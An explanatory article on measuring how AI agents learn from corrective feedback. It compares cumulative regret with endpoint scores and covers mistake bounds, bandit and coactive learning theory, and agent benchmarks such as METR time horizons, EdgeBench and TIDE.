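# Regret and final scores as measures of how AI agents learn from correction

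## What is regret, and what does it count that a final score does not?

Regret measures how much worse a learner does in total, over a whole run of decisions, than a reference strategy would have done on the same decisions. It comes from statistics and game theory and is the standard measure in online learning, the branch of machine learning that studies programs that must act before they get feedback. Researchers have more recently applied it to AI agents that run on language models. The most widely used scores for these agents instead record whether the agent had the right result at the end, so two agents can score the same even if one had to be corrected far more often.

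### Agents, attempts and corrections

A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce text in reply to text. An AI agent is a language model plus a scaffold, which is ordinary software that lets the model use tools (run a command, open a file, search the web), returns the results, and repeats this until the task ends. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, works with agents of this kind, as its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains.

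An attempt is one scored try at a task, which may be followed by feedback. Whoever runs the evaluation decides its size, which can be a whole job, such as fixing a bug, or a single move in a game. An agent can learn from repeated attempts only if information from one reaches the next. METR runs each task six times independently, so the results show how reliable the agent is but not how it responds to failure.

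Corrective feedback is information that reaches the agent after an action and tells it that the action was wrong, where it was wrong, or what to do instead. The person or system that gives the corrections and bears responsibility for the result is the overseer. Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, distinguish four grades of feedback, using a puzzle in which a solver must find a hidden chain of reasoning steps. The same grades fit office work. Suppose an agent prepares an invoice in five steps and applies the wrong tax rate in step three. The overseer could tell it:

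- that the invoice is wrong, and nothing more;
- that the first mistake is in step three;
- that step three should use the reduced rate;
- the whole answer, by handing over the correct invoice.

The number of mistakes an agent has to make before it gets things right depends heavily on which of these kinds of feedback it receives, and Xu and colleagues derive this relationship mathematically. Feedback can also be incomplete. Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi's 2026 foreword to Orabona's textbook *Online Learning* (2019) gives the example of a spam filter that gets feedback from users only on emails that reach the inbox, so nobody corrects it when it throws away a genuine message.

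A correction can change what an agent does in two ways. In in-context learning, the correction goes into the text the model reads before its next attempt, and the model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how it responds) stay the same. Retraining changes the weights. Park, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, used the simplest form of in-context learning, pasting the full history of earlier losses into the prompt before each round. This made the prompt longer every round, and for runs of 500 rounds they supplied running totals instead. What an agent learns in context is lost when the session ends unless someone saves it and adds it to a later prompt. A change to the weights lasts beyond the session but requires a separate round of training.

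### The definition

To compute regret, an evaluator has to fix three things. The loss is a number that says how costly one attempt was; in the simplest case it is 1 for a wrong attempt and 0 for a right one, though it could equally be a sum of money. The horizon, written T, is the number of attempts over which the evaluator adds up the losses. The comparator is the policy against which the evaluator measures the agent, for example the best single fixed action or an experienced human mentor. Regret is then the agent's total loss minus the comparator's total loss:

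$$\text{Regret}_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(x_t)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(u)$$

Here $x_t$ is what the agent does on attempt $t$, $u$ is what the comparator does, and $\ell_t$ is the loss on that attempt. The agent need not see the loss. In the setting of Xu and colleagues, it receives feedback only in words, and the evaluator uses a hidden numerical score to calculate the regret.

The subtraction is needed because total loss alone does not distinguish a slow learner from a hard problem. Orabona introduces the idea with a guessing game. In each round, an opponent secretly picks a number between 0 and 1, the player guesses it, and the player's loss is the squared distance between the two. If the opponent's numbers vary widely, every player will lose a lot. Orabona therefore compares the player with the best single guess in hindsight, which is the average of all the opponent's numbers. That guess also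 does badly when the numbers vary widely, and the difference between the two total losses is how much less the player could have lost by making that guess in every round.

Much of the theory concerns how fast regret grows as T increases. Suppose the comparator makes no errors and the agent always gets one attempt in five wrong. The agent's regret is 20 after 100 attempts and 200 after 1,000, so it grows in proportion to T, and the agent is not improving. If regret grows like the square root of T, it is 10 after 100 attempts and 100 after 10,000, so regret per attempt falls from 0.1 to 0.01. Theorists call an algorithm "no-regret" if its regret per attempt tends towards zero. The name is slightly misleading, because total regret can still rise without limit.

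In the guessing game, a player who always guesses the average of the numbers so far has a regret of at most 4 + 4 ln T over T rounds, whatever the opponent does. Over 1,000 rounds, that limit is about 32, or 0.03 a round. Over ten rounds it is about 13, which is no help because the total loss over ten rounds cannot exceed 10 anyway. The formula limits how fast regret grows, so it is useful only for long runs. An overseer who expects to correct an agent a handful of times needs to know the actual count.

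Orabona traces the concept of regret to the statistician Leonard Savage in 1951. Savage called the quantity "loss" and disliked the term "regret", which seemed to him "charged with emotion". The name apparently came from John Milnor. An agent can have regret in this sense without feeling anything, or even knowing what its regret is.

The formula gives cumulative regret, and "regret" without an adjective means this throughout. Simple regret is how much worse the agent's final choice is than the best one available. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, explain when to minimise each. In a trial of treatments for a severe disease, every wrong treatment harms a patient, so cumulative regret matters. A company testing formulas for a skin cream finishes its tests before it sells anything, so it should care about the simple regret of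 the product it finally sells, and the poor formulas it tried along the way are irrelevant.

Low cumulative regret and a good final result can conflict. Bubeck and colleagues proved that the lower the cumulative regret an algorithm guarantees, the higher the lower bound on its simple regret. To be confident about which option is best, a learner has to keep trying options that look worse, which adds to its cumulative regret. Low cumulative regret is therefore not a stricter version of a good final result.

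### Ten attempts

Suppose agents A and B each do the same kind of task ten times, and an overseer corrects them after every wrong attempt. Agent A gets the first two attempts wrong, agent B gets the first seven wrong, and both get all their later attempts right. Each error has a loss of 1, and the comparator is a worker who makes no errors.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong attempts | 1–2 | 1–7 |
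| Result on attempt 10 | right | right |
| Simple regret | 0 | 0 |
| Regret over ten attempts | 2 | 7 |
| Mean accuracy | 0.8 | 0.3 |

An endpoint score, which measures only the final result, is the same for both agents. So is a score for succeeding at least once in the ten attempts. Regret and mean accuracy both distinguish the agents. In this simple case they carry the same information, because regret against an errorless comparator is the error rate times the number of attempts. The choice of comparator matters when some errors were unavoidable. If the task depends on a house rule that no newcomer could have known, a fair comparator also gets the first attempt wrong, and the agents' regrets drop to 1 and 6.

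The totals also leave things out. A and B have identical records after two attempts, so stopping the evaluation there would not distinguish them. If they continued without another error, both would count as no-regret learners, because both totals have stopped growing. An agent that was wrong only on attempts 9 and 10 would have a regret of 2, like A, and an evaluator who ignored the endpoint score would miss that it finishes wrong.

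An overseer has practical reasons to prefer A. An error can do damage that a later right answer does not undo, as in the medical trial. Corrections also take somebody's time. At ten minutes each, A's take 20 minutes and B's take 70. An agent also keeps making the error until it learns. If each attempt is one day's batch of invoices, A stops sending out wrong ones after two working days, and B continues for another five.

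The strength of these reasons depends on the work. If the errors happen in a sandbox and an automatic test supplies the corrections, the overseer, like the cream manufacturer, may reasonably look only at the final result. Some mistakes also take more work to correct than others. In a note on the limits of its own measurements, METR (2026) warns that an AI that needs half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways and need more human labour for each intervention. A loss of 1 for every error ignores this difference, but an evaluator can choose a loss that includes it.

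Real agents can reach the same final score at different speeds. *TIDE* (2026), a framework for diagnosing how agents improve during a task, criticises the usual success rate for counting a one-step success the same as a success after long wandering. In its tests on AlfWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both had a success rate of 80.7%, but Gemini's successes generally came earlier. The agents were reacting to their surroundings within a task, with no overseer correcting them, so the result is evidence that a final score can hide an agent's pace, but only indirect evidence that it can hide how an agent responds to correction.

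### What a prominent endpoint score was built for

METR's 50% time horizon is among the most prominent endpoint measures in late 2026. It is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, that an AI agent has a 50% chance of completing. It is unrelated to the horizon T in the regret formula, and it is not the length of time an agent can work alone. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They timed human professionals on software and research tasks, ran agents on the same tasks, and reduced each run to success or failure. For each agent, they fitted a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time, and took the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

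Models quickly reach the top of individual benchmarks, and a test hard enough for a current model is useless for one from 2019, so Kwa and colleagues wanted a single scale, in human terms, that could measure both. On that scale, GPT-2, from 2019, has a time horizon of 2 seconds, and o3, from 2025, has one of about 110 minutes. METR was still working with the measure in November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) included an appendix on time-horizon diagnostics. The scale works as intended for following progress across several orders of magnitude, but it is not perfectly even. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

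METR notes that its suite has no tasks involving multi-turn interaction with a human. The suite therefore cannot show whether an AI with a three-year time horizon could do a three-year project alone, or only with the feedback a manager would normally give.

An endpoint score can still partly reflect an agent's ability to recover from errors, because an agent that cannot recover will fail long tasks. Based on transcripts of failed runs, Kwa and colleagues name better adaptation to mistakes as one apparent cause of the rise in time horizons. Repetition of failed actions accounted for 12 of 31 failures by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and for 2 of 32 by the later model o1, whose failures came on harder tasks. They could not have determined from the time horizon alone how much of the improvement came from adaptation and how much from, say, better reasoning.

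Overseers have to decide what to measure before they rely on an AI agent. Should an evaluation meant to inform oversight score the mistakes the agent makes before reaching a right answer? Would a low total mean that overseers can correct the agent?

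## How much regret is unavoidable, given the kind of correction the agent receives?

An agent that starts out ignorant of an overseer's rules will make some mistakes. The number depends on how many possibilities it has to rule out and how many each correction eliminates. Theorists can work out the exact number in some simple settings, but their results are less complete for corrections in words, which matter most for language-model agents.

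### Ten mistakes for 1,024 rules

*Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (Littlestone, 1988) studies a learner that answers a series of yes-or-no questions and finds out after each one whether it was right. One fixed rule determines all the right answers, and the learner starts with a finite list of candidate rules that includes the true one.

Suppose a firm sells ten kinds of product, each of which takes either the standard tax rate or the reduced one. An agent has to choose the rate for one invoice at a time, and each invoice covers one product. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to assign two rates to ten products, so the agent has 1,024 candidate rules. Littlestone's halving algorithm would handle the job like this:

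1. Keep a list of all the rules that fit every correction so far.
2. For each new invoice, check which rate each rule on the list implies, and choose the rate that most of them imply.
3. After the correction, cross off every rule that implied the wrong rate.

The algorithm answers with the majority of the rules still on its list, so each mistake eliminates at least half of them. Ten mistakes are enough to reduce 1,024 rules to one. The true rule is never eliminated, so it must be the one left, and the algorithm makes no more mistakes. In general, the number of mistakes is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of candidate rules. This limit is the same for a hundred invoices as for a million. The proof also works if the algorithm updates its list only after mistakes, so the overseer does not need to confirm right answers.

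No algorithm can guarantee fewer than ten mistakes on this job. An adversary can send one invoice for each of the ten products and declare the agent's answer wrong every time. Because each product's rate is independent of the others, some candidate rule will always fit all ten corrections.

The number of unavoidable mistakes depends on more than the number of candidate rules. Suppose instead that exactly one of the firm's 1,024 customers is entitled to the reduced rate. There are again 1,024 candidate rules, but an agent that charges everyone the standard rate until corrected makes only one mistake. Littlestone showed that, for any finite list of candidates, the exact number is how many times an adversary can declare the learner wrong while at least one candidate still fits. This number, now called the Littlestone dimension, is ten for the products and one for the customers. *Optimal Learning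 of Logical Semantics from Data* (2026) restates the proof that it can never exceed the halving algorithm's limit.

The limit covers how many mistakes the learner makes, but not when it makes them. Littlestone points out that one example could come up repeatedly before the learner sees any others. If an agent's first 5,000 invoices are all for the same product, it may make nine of its ten mistakes after that.

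The result also depends on the true rule being on the list. If the firm makes exceptions that no candidate captures, regret is naturally measured against the best rule on the list, which also makes some errors. For this case, *Model Theory and Machine Learning* (2018) states that no algorithm can guarantee an expected regret below $\sqrt{dT/8}$, where $d$ is the Littlestone dimension and $T$ is the number of invoices. With a dimension of ten and 1,000 invoices, this bound is about 35 more mistakes than the best rule makes, and it rises with the number of invoices.

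### When the agent sees only a score

An agent told only that its answer is wrong can infer the right one if there are two possible answers, but if there are more, it may have to try several. The standard model of this situation is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. In each round the agent picks one of several options and sees the reward for that option only. The rewards vary at random, so the agent learns little from one try about how good an option is on average.

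A common method is the upper confidence bound, or UCB. For each option, the algorithm takes the average reward so far and adds a margin, which is larger for options it has tried less. It then picks the option with the highest total, so the margin leads it to try neglected options.

Bubeck and colleagues give two optimal growth rates for regret in bandit problems. Across all problems with a given number of options, the worst-case regret over T attempts is on the order of √T. On any one fixed problem, regret can grow as slowly as ln T times a constant that depends on the problem.

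A rough calculation shows how regret can grow with the square root of the number of attempts in some cases and only logarithmically in others. An agent needs about $1/g^2$ attempts to tell apart two options whose average rewards differ by $g$, so the smallest difference it can reliably detect over 10,000 attempts is about 0.01. If it settles on the worse option, it loses 0.01 on each of 10,000 attempts, or 100 in total, which is √10,000. The agent would detect a larger difference sooner and would lose less reward by missing a smaller one. If it keeps choosing between the same two options for much longer, it eventually works out which is better, and from then on its regret grows only logarithmically.

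The √T rate is both an upper bound and a lower bound. An upper bound, which is what people usually mean by a regret bound, is a proof that a particular algorithm's regret never exceeds a stated amount on any problem in a class. A lower bound is a proof that every possible algorithm has at least a stated amount of regret on some problem in the class. Only a lower bound shows that regret is unavoidable, and then only in the worst case, since an agent that happens to start with the best option and stays with it has no regret.

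### When the overseer improves the answer

People who correct work usually edit what is there. They seldom give it a numerical score, and they often could not produce the ideal version themselves. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012) formalized this kind of correction in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*. In coactive learning, the system presents an answer and the user returns one that is somewhat better, though not necessarily the best. Suppose a search engine lists pages A, B, C and D, and the user clicks on B and D. The system can infer that the user would prefer the order B, D, A, C, even if some other order would be better still.

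In the model, each answer has a value to the user that the system never sees. Regret is the value of the best answer minus the value of the one presented, added up over all rounds. A number α between 0 and 1 measures the quality of the corrections. If α is 0.1, each correction closes at least a tenth of the gap in value between the presented answer and the best one.

Shivaswamy and Joachims's basic algorithm describes each answer by a list of numerical features and keeps a weight for each feature. It presents the answer with the highest weighted total. After a correction, it adds the features of the user's version to the weights and subtracts the features of its own. They proved that its total regret is at most

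$$\frac{2R\,\lVert w_*\rVert}{\alpha}\sqrt{T}+\frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\xi_t$$

where $w_*$ stands for the user's true weights, $R$ is the maximum length of a feature vector, and $\xi_t$ is the amount by which correction $t$ falls short of the promised quality.

The proof tracks the overlap between the system's weights and the user's (the product $w \cdot w_*$), which each correction increases by exactly the value it adds. This overlap cannot exceed the length of the system's weights times the length of the user's. The system's weights lengthen at most in proportion to √T, because the presented answer already had the highest total, so no update points in the direction of the current weights. The total value added by corrections therefore also grows at most in proportion to √T. Since each correction closes at least a fraction α of the gap, the same limit applies to the total gap, up to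 a factor of 1/α.

Suppose $R\lVert w_*\rVert$ is 1, so that an answer can fall short by at most 2 and the largest possible regret over 10,000 rounds is 20,000. The bound is 200 if every correction is a perfect answer, and 2,000 if every correction closes only a tenth of the gap. In both cases, it grows like √T.

Perfect corrections do not remove the √T either. Shivaswamy and Joachims constructed a series of tasks that each depend on a feature no other task shares. The user always returns the best answer, but the learner gains nothing from it because the next task is unrelated. An overseer can expect a correction to reduce later mistakes only if the later tasks have something in common with the corrected one.

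The second term of the bound covers faulty corrections. To see how common these might be, Shivaswamy and Joachims used records of 16 students answering ten questions with Google. They moved the results each student had clicked to the top of the list, then compared this order with the original using relevance judgements from five human assessors. The new order was better in about 60% of cases and worse in about 10%. In most of the rest, the clicks left the order unchanged. The corrections were still useful when the researchers had secretly reversed the original results. But if a tenth of corrections make things worse throughout a long run, the second term grows in proportion to T, and the bound no longer guarantees that the system improves.

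The guarantee also requires the system and the user to judge answers by the same features, as *Coactive Critiquing* (2016) notes. If a user keeps softening the tone of an agent's letters but none of the agent's features represents tone, no set of weights will capture the preference. The basic result has carried over to robotics, where *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (2021) treats coactive learning as a special case and arrives at the same √T worst case.

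### Corrections in words

An edited answer shows the agent what the user prefers, but a sentence of feedback can also explain why, or rule out a whole group of mistakes at once. To analyse this mathematically, Xu and colleagues needed to represent what an agent can learn from a sentence without listing every possible sentence.

In their framework, each action earns a reward between 0 and 1, but the agent receives only feedback in words and never sees the reward. A hypothesis is a text that describes the problem fully enough to determine both the rewards and the feedback. For a film recommender, it might describe the user's tastes. The agent has a set of candidate hypotheses, like the list of tax rules.

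A hypothesis verifier takes an action, the feedback on it and a hypothesis, and returns a penalty if the three are inconsistent. Xu and colleagues compare it to a unit test in programming. A hypothesis that passes is consistent with the feedback so far but may still be false. In their example, an agent guesses the tosses of a coin that lands heads with a probability of 0, 0.1 or 0.5. If the agent guesses heads and the feedback is "match", the verifier rules out 0 and leaves the other two hypotheses. A comment that the coin seems to favour tails could rule out more.

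The framework rests on three assumptions:

- The true hypothesis is among the candidates, and the agent can work out from any hypothesis how much reward each action would earn.
- The agent has a verifier, so it can tell how well a hypothesis fits the feedback.
- The feedback is unbiased, meaning that on average no other hypothesis fits it better than the true one.

The third assumption allows occasional misreadings but not systematic ones. Xu and colleagues show that a persistent bias in the verifier, or a persistent error in working out rewards, adds a term to the regret bound that grows in proportion to T, so it does not average out over long runs.

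Xu and colleagues measure the difficulty of a problem by its "transfer eluder dimension". This is the length of the longest possible series of actions in which each action's reward is still uncertain after the feedback on all the earlier ones. A reward is uncertain if two hypotheses fit that feedback but disagree about the reward. If each piece of feedback eliminates many hypotheses, few actions remain uncertain for long and the dimension is small. They also proved that, by this measure, feedback in words is no harder to learn from than rewards, as long as the verifier can use it to distinguish hypotheses that imply different rewards.

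They calculated the dimension for their puzzle of hidden reasoning steps under each of the four grades of feedback. The table shows the dimension for five steps with ten options each. The last column is a separate count of the wrong attempts a careful agent might need in the worst case if it simply eliminates options.

| Feedback after a wrong attempt | Order of the dimension (S options, L steps) | With 10 options and 5 steps | Wrong attempts in the worst case |
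|---|---|---|---|
| The solution is wrong | S^L | 100,000 | 99,999 |
| Where the first mistake is | S × L | 50 | 45 |
| Where the first mistake is, and the right option for that step | L | 5 | 5 |
| The whole solution | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the agent learns only that its solution is wrong, each wrong attempt eliminates one of the 10⁵ chains. If it learns where the first mistake is, it can solve the steps in order, making at most nine wrong tries on each of the five. If it also receives the right option for that step, it makes at most one wrong try per step. An adversary who delays choosing the solution for as long as possible can force all the numbers in the last column, so they are unavoidable in the worst case for this puzzle.

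A language model would rarely do this badly on real work, because it can rule out most of the 100,000 chains as absurd from the start. But the table shows why regret figures are hard to interpret without knowing what feedback the agent received. Solving the puzzle after 40 wrong attempts is extraordinarily fast if the agent was told only "wrong" each time, but it is almost the worst a methodical agent can do if the overseer pointed out the first mistake each time. An evaluator comparing two agents by regret therefore has to give both the same kind of correction.

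### An algorithm for learning from words

Xu and colleagues also designed an algorithm, HELiX, that has a regret bound in this framework. It begins with a random action and then repeats these steps:

1. Discard the hypotheses that fit the feedback so far clearly worse than the best-fitting one.
2. Check whether some action is the best choice under every remaining hypothesis. If so, take it.
3. If not, find the hypothesis that promises the highest reward, and take the action that is best under it.

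The third step follows the same optimistic principle as UCB. If the hypothesis correctly predicts a high reward, the agent earns it. Otherwise, the feedback helps eliminate the hypothesis. The second step stops the search once further information could not change the decision. Without it, an agent that has already been told which action is best might keep testing the others to find out exactly how bad they are.

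HELiX's regret grows at most in proportion to $T^{3/4}$ times the square root of the transfer eluder dimension, ignoring logarithmic factors. Over T = 10,000 attempts, $T^{3/4}$ is 1,000, compared with 100 for √T. The bound grows faster than √T because it assumes almost nothing about the verifier. Xu and colleagues recover the √T rate for one well-behaved type of verifier, in which the penalty is a squared error.

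They then built a practical version in which a language model carries out each step. The model proposes three hypotheses and an action for each, and scores every action under every hypothesis. If one action scores highest under all three, the agent takes it. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest single score. The model is supposed to propose hypotheses that fit what has happened, but no separate verifier checks that they do.

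Xu and colleagues tested this version on Battleship, where the agent has 20 shots to sink three hidden ships, and on Minesweeper, where it has 20 turns to uncover the safe squares. HELiX collected more reward in both games than a baseline in which the same model proposed one hypothesis and one action per turn. It also did better than a variant without the consensus check in step 2. In ten Battleship games the researchers checked by hand, the model's proposals included the true hypothesis at about 96% of the steps.

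The tests are only modest evidence about correction. Both agents had the same number of turns, but HELiX used about four times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes), so some of its advantage may come from the extra computation. The model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, which is about two years old by late 2026, and a newer model might gain less from the scaffold or use it better. The feedback was hits, misses and partly revealed maps. Nobody told the agent what it should have done, so the games don't show how well agents use an overseer's corrections.

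The bound is of little use at this scale. With 20 turns and a dimension of 5, the formula gives about 21 before constants and logarithms are included, but regret cannot exceed 20.

Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody can calculate the transfer eluder dimension for a language model in use, so it is useful for analysis but evaluators can't measure it. They are unsure whether current models propose sufficiently varied hypotheses or score actions fairly. The dimension also does not give a lower bound on regret. If the feedback always names the best action but the rewards of the other actions could be anything, the dimension is infinite, yet HELiX solves the problem after one step. For verbal corrections in general, then, the theory gives an upper bound on one algorithm's regret but does not establish how much regret is unavoidable.

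### What a good bound still permits

*Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) summarises the conflict between low cumulative regret and a good final choice in one inequality. If $R_n$ is the expected cumulative regret after $n$ attempts and $r_n$ is the expected simple regret, then for some constant $C$,

$$r_n \ge e^{-C R_n}$$

An algorithm with the best possible cumulative regret, of order ln n, tries each inferior option only about ln n times. With so few tries, there is a real chance that the best option looks poor by chance. The algorithm's simple regret therefore falls no faster than a power of 1/n. An algorithm that tries all the options equally often has a large cumulative regret, but its chance of picking the wrong option at the end shrinks exponentially with n.

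This conflict may not matter much in practice. Bubeck and colleagues say their proof of the conflict should be read as a result about very long runs. In their simulations with 20 options, UCB made better final choices than equal sampling at moderate run lengths. Equal sampling should eventually overtake UCB, but they never saw this happen because the simple regret would by then have been too small for the computer to represent. An overseer who corrects an agent a few dozen times has no reason to assume that low regret along the way will make the final choice worse.

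*Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) compares regret bounds with "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantees. The user of a PAC algorithm chooses a tolerance. The guarantee is that, with high probability, the number of attempts that fall short of the best by more than this tolerance will stay below a fixed limit, however long the run.

A regret guarantee and a PAC guarantee each allow a failure that the other forbids. If an agent makes a complete error on attempts 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, its regret grows only logarithmically, which is excellent. But it never stops making the error, and a PAC guarantee would forbid that. If an agent instead has a shortfall of 0.05 on every attempt and the tolerance is 0.1, it satisfies the PAC guarantee because no attempt exceeds the tolerance. But its regret after 10,000 attempts is 500 and still growing in proportion to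 the number of attempts. Many PAC algorithms behave like this because they stop learning once they are good enough.

Dann and colleagues proved that no algorithm can offer both guarantees on all bandit problems, even with only two options, if the tolerance is small and the regret guarantee concerns the average over all possible runs. Suppose option A has an average reward of 0.6 and option B has 0.5. To satisfy a PAC guarantee with a tolerance below 0.1, the agent must at some point stop trying B. In another problem, B's average reward is 0.7, but its early results look just as poor through bad luck. The agent will then stop trying B and lose 0.1 on every later attempt. This is unlikely, but it happens often enough to make the average regret grow in proportion to T. The agent can avoid this only by continuing to try B forever, which breaks the PAC guarantee.

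Dann and colleagues' remedy, Uniform-PAC, limits the number of errors at every tolerance simultaneously. With high probability, an algorithm with this property both converges on the best policy and has low regret. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because the guarantee may fail in a small fraction of runs. They constructed such an algorithm, but for problems with a finite number of situations and actions, which is far from what a language-model agent faces.

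An overseer's choice between the guarantees depends on which failure is worse. Dann and colleagues give the example of drug treatment, where a regret total does not distinguish a few severe complications from many minor side effects. An overseer who can tolerate small flaws but not the return of a serious error would prefer the PAC guarantee, while one for whom small losses add up, as in pricing, would prefer the regret bound.

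### Why a measured curve does not prove a bound

These guarantees all apply to a fully specified algorithm on a defined class of problems, and an evaluator testing a language model has neither. The evaluator can plot the model's mistakes over a number of attempts, but any finite record is consistent with very different patterns of later mistakes.

The agent that errs on attempts 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on makes ten mistakes in its first 1,000 attempts, the last on attempt 512. The halving algorithm, working through its 1,024 tax rules, could make ten mistakes on the same attempts. It would then never make another, whereas the first agent would err again on attempt 1,024. An evaluator who had only the first 1,000 results could not tell the two agents apart.

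Using a language model inside a proven algorithm does not ensure that the algorithm's guarantee holds. The theorem about HELiX assumes a search through all the hypotheses and a verifier that meets the stated conditions, but the version that played Battleship used three hypotheses and had a model judge whether they fitted. A measured curve can show that a guarantee fails. If an agent makes an eleventh mistake on the tax rates, either it is not running the halving algorithm correctly or one of the assumptions is false. If it stops at ten, the evaluator has learned only how that model did on those tasks, with that kind of correction, for that many attempts.

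## What does a performance curve reward, and what has happened when benchmarks scored it?

An evaluator who cannot prove a regret bound for a language model can still plot an anytime curve, which shows an agent's performance against how much of a resource it has used, such as attempts, steps, hours or tokens.

Curves like this are standard in black-box optimisation, where a program looks for the best input to a function that it can evaluate but not inspect. The function might be a simulation that takes an hour to rate one car design. Researchers compare search programs by plotting the best value found so far against the number of evaluations. They have little reason to plot the poor designs, because nobody builds them. The word "anytime" comes from research on planning, where Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy used it in the late 1980s for programs that give a usable answer whenever someone interrupts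 them.

Evaluators of AI agents have adopted the performance curve and, often, the practice of recording only the best result so far. This works for a designer who can discard failures, but less well for an overseer if every failure reaches a customer.

### Three ways to turn a curve into a number

To rank agents, evaluators usually reduce each curve to one number. They can take its value at a fixed budget, the time the agent takes to reach a threshold, or the area under the curve. Dividing the area by the length of the run gives the curve's average height.

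*EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark from ByteDance's Seed research team, has data for all three. Agents work for 12 hours on each of 134 tasks, from software engineering to formal mathematics, and the curve records the best score so far. The table compares two of the models. Its last row approximates the average using the scores at every second hour.

| Summary | GPT-5.4 | GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Score at 12 hours | 39.3 | 37.4 |
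| Time to reach a score of 36.5 | 6 hours | 10 hours |
| Average height, hours 2 to 12 | 36.4 | 33.3 |

The models finish only 1.9 points apart, but GPT-5.4 reaches 36.5 four hours sooner. This comparison depends on the threshold chosen. With a threshold of 38, there would be no time to record for GLM-5.1, because it never reached that score.

A model's score depends on the budget the evaluator sets. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with token budgets ten to a thousand times the usual ones. On several benchmarks, scores kept rising well beyond the usual budget. Newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets, so a test with a small budget can understate progress. The researchers, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, recommend reporting how performance changes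 with the amount of computation used.

A performance curve penalizes a model only for using the resource on the horizontal axis. In McFadyen and colleagues' main experiment, a model could submit up to 999 answers to one task, and in one condition it learned after each submission whether the answer was right. The only penalty for a wrong answer was the tokens the model had used. If an overseer had to read every submission, each wrong answer would also take up the overseer's time.

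### How the area relates to regret

*TIDE* uses the area under the curve as its main score and calls it Area Under Variation. Let $P_t$ be the share of tasks that an agent has solved within its first $t$ turns, where a turn is one action and the environment's response. With a horizon of $T$ turns, the area is

$$\text{AUV}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\frac{P_t+P_{t+1}}{2}$$

The link to regret is easiest to see for a single task. Suppose the agent solves it at turn $s$. Its curve is 0 before that turn and 1 afterwards. The turn on which it jumps from 0 to 1 adds one half to the sum, and each of the $T-s$ remaining turns adds 1. The task therefore contributes

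$$\frac{T-s+\tfrac12}{T}=1-\frac{s-\tfrac12}{T}$$

An unsolved task contributes 0, and the area for the whole benchmark is the average over all tasks.

Suppose an agent incurs a loss of 1 for each turn that ends with the task unsolved and ½ for the turn on which it solves the task. The total loss is then $s-\tfrac12$ for a task solved at turn $s$ and $T$ for an unsolved task. The area is 1 minus the average total loss per task divided by $T$. If a comparator has area $A^*$ and the agent has area $A$, the agent's average regret per task is $T(A^*-A)$. Changing the comparator shifts every agent's regret by the same amount, so it doesn't affect how the agents rank.

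The penalty for delay is linear, so with a horizon of 60 turns, each extra turn lowers the score by a sixtieth of the task's value, whether it is the second or the fiftieth. A solution on the last turn scores less than 0.01, almost the same as a failure. An evaluator who cares much more about whether the agent finishes than about when should not rank agents by area under the curve alone.

This regret measures delay, which is only loosely related to mistakes. An agent that needs ten correct moves to cross a house has the same regret as one that makes nine wrong moves and then a right one. On tasks that need several steps, no agent can reach an area of 1 under the curve. *TIDE* suggests estimating a practical ceiling by running the best available models many times.

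### Equal success, unequal areas

Three pairs of results from *TIDE* show what the area adds and what it can hide. AlfWorld is the set of simulated household tasks, and WebShop is a simulated online shop where the agent must buy a product that fits a description. The last column follows from the formula above, because an agent's area divided by its success rate depends only on when its successes came.

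| Task set and horizon | Agent | Success rate (%) | Area (%) | Average turn of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlfWorld, 60 turns | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80.7 | 59.0 | 17 |
| AlfWorld, 60 turns | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.7 | 62.9 | 14 |
| AlfWorld, 60 turns | gpt-oss-120b | 50.7 | 29.0 | 26 |
| AlfWorld, 60 turns | GLM-4-32B | 37.9 | 29.0 | 15 |
| WebShop, 15 turns | gpt-oss-120b | 26.2 | 11.1 | 9 |
| WebShop, 15 turns | GLM-4-32B | 25.4 | 17.2 | 5 |

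In the first pair, Gemini is about three turns faster. On WebShop, the two measures rank the agents in opposite order. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b completed four more of the 500 purchases than GLM-4-32B but took almost four more turns per success. With a longer horizon, that delay would count for less. If neither agent solved any more tasks, gpt-oss-120b would overtake GLM-4-32B at a horizon of about 130 turns. *TIDE* sets each horizon near the point where the agents' success rates level off, which is reasonable, but someone who valued the four extra purchases could defend a much longer one.

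The middle pair shows why the area should not be published without the success rate. On AlfWorld, gpt-oss-120b and GLM-4-32B have identical areas, but gpt-oss-120b solved 71 of 140 tasks and GLM-4-32B solved 53. An overseer who needed the tasks finished would want to know about that 18-task difference.

A low area doesn't explain why an agent was slow. To identify one cause, *TIDE* also calculates a loop ratio, the share of all actions that are looped. A cycle is a series of actions that returns the environment to exactly its earlier state. One cycle can be sensible, as when an agent opens a drawer, finds nothing useful and closes it. If the agent immediately repeats the same cycle, the repeated actions count as looped. An action that changes nothing is a cycle of length one, so an agent that clicks a dead button five times in a row has four looped actions.

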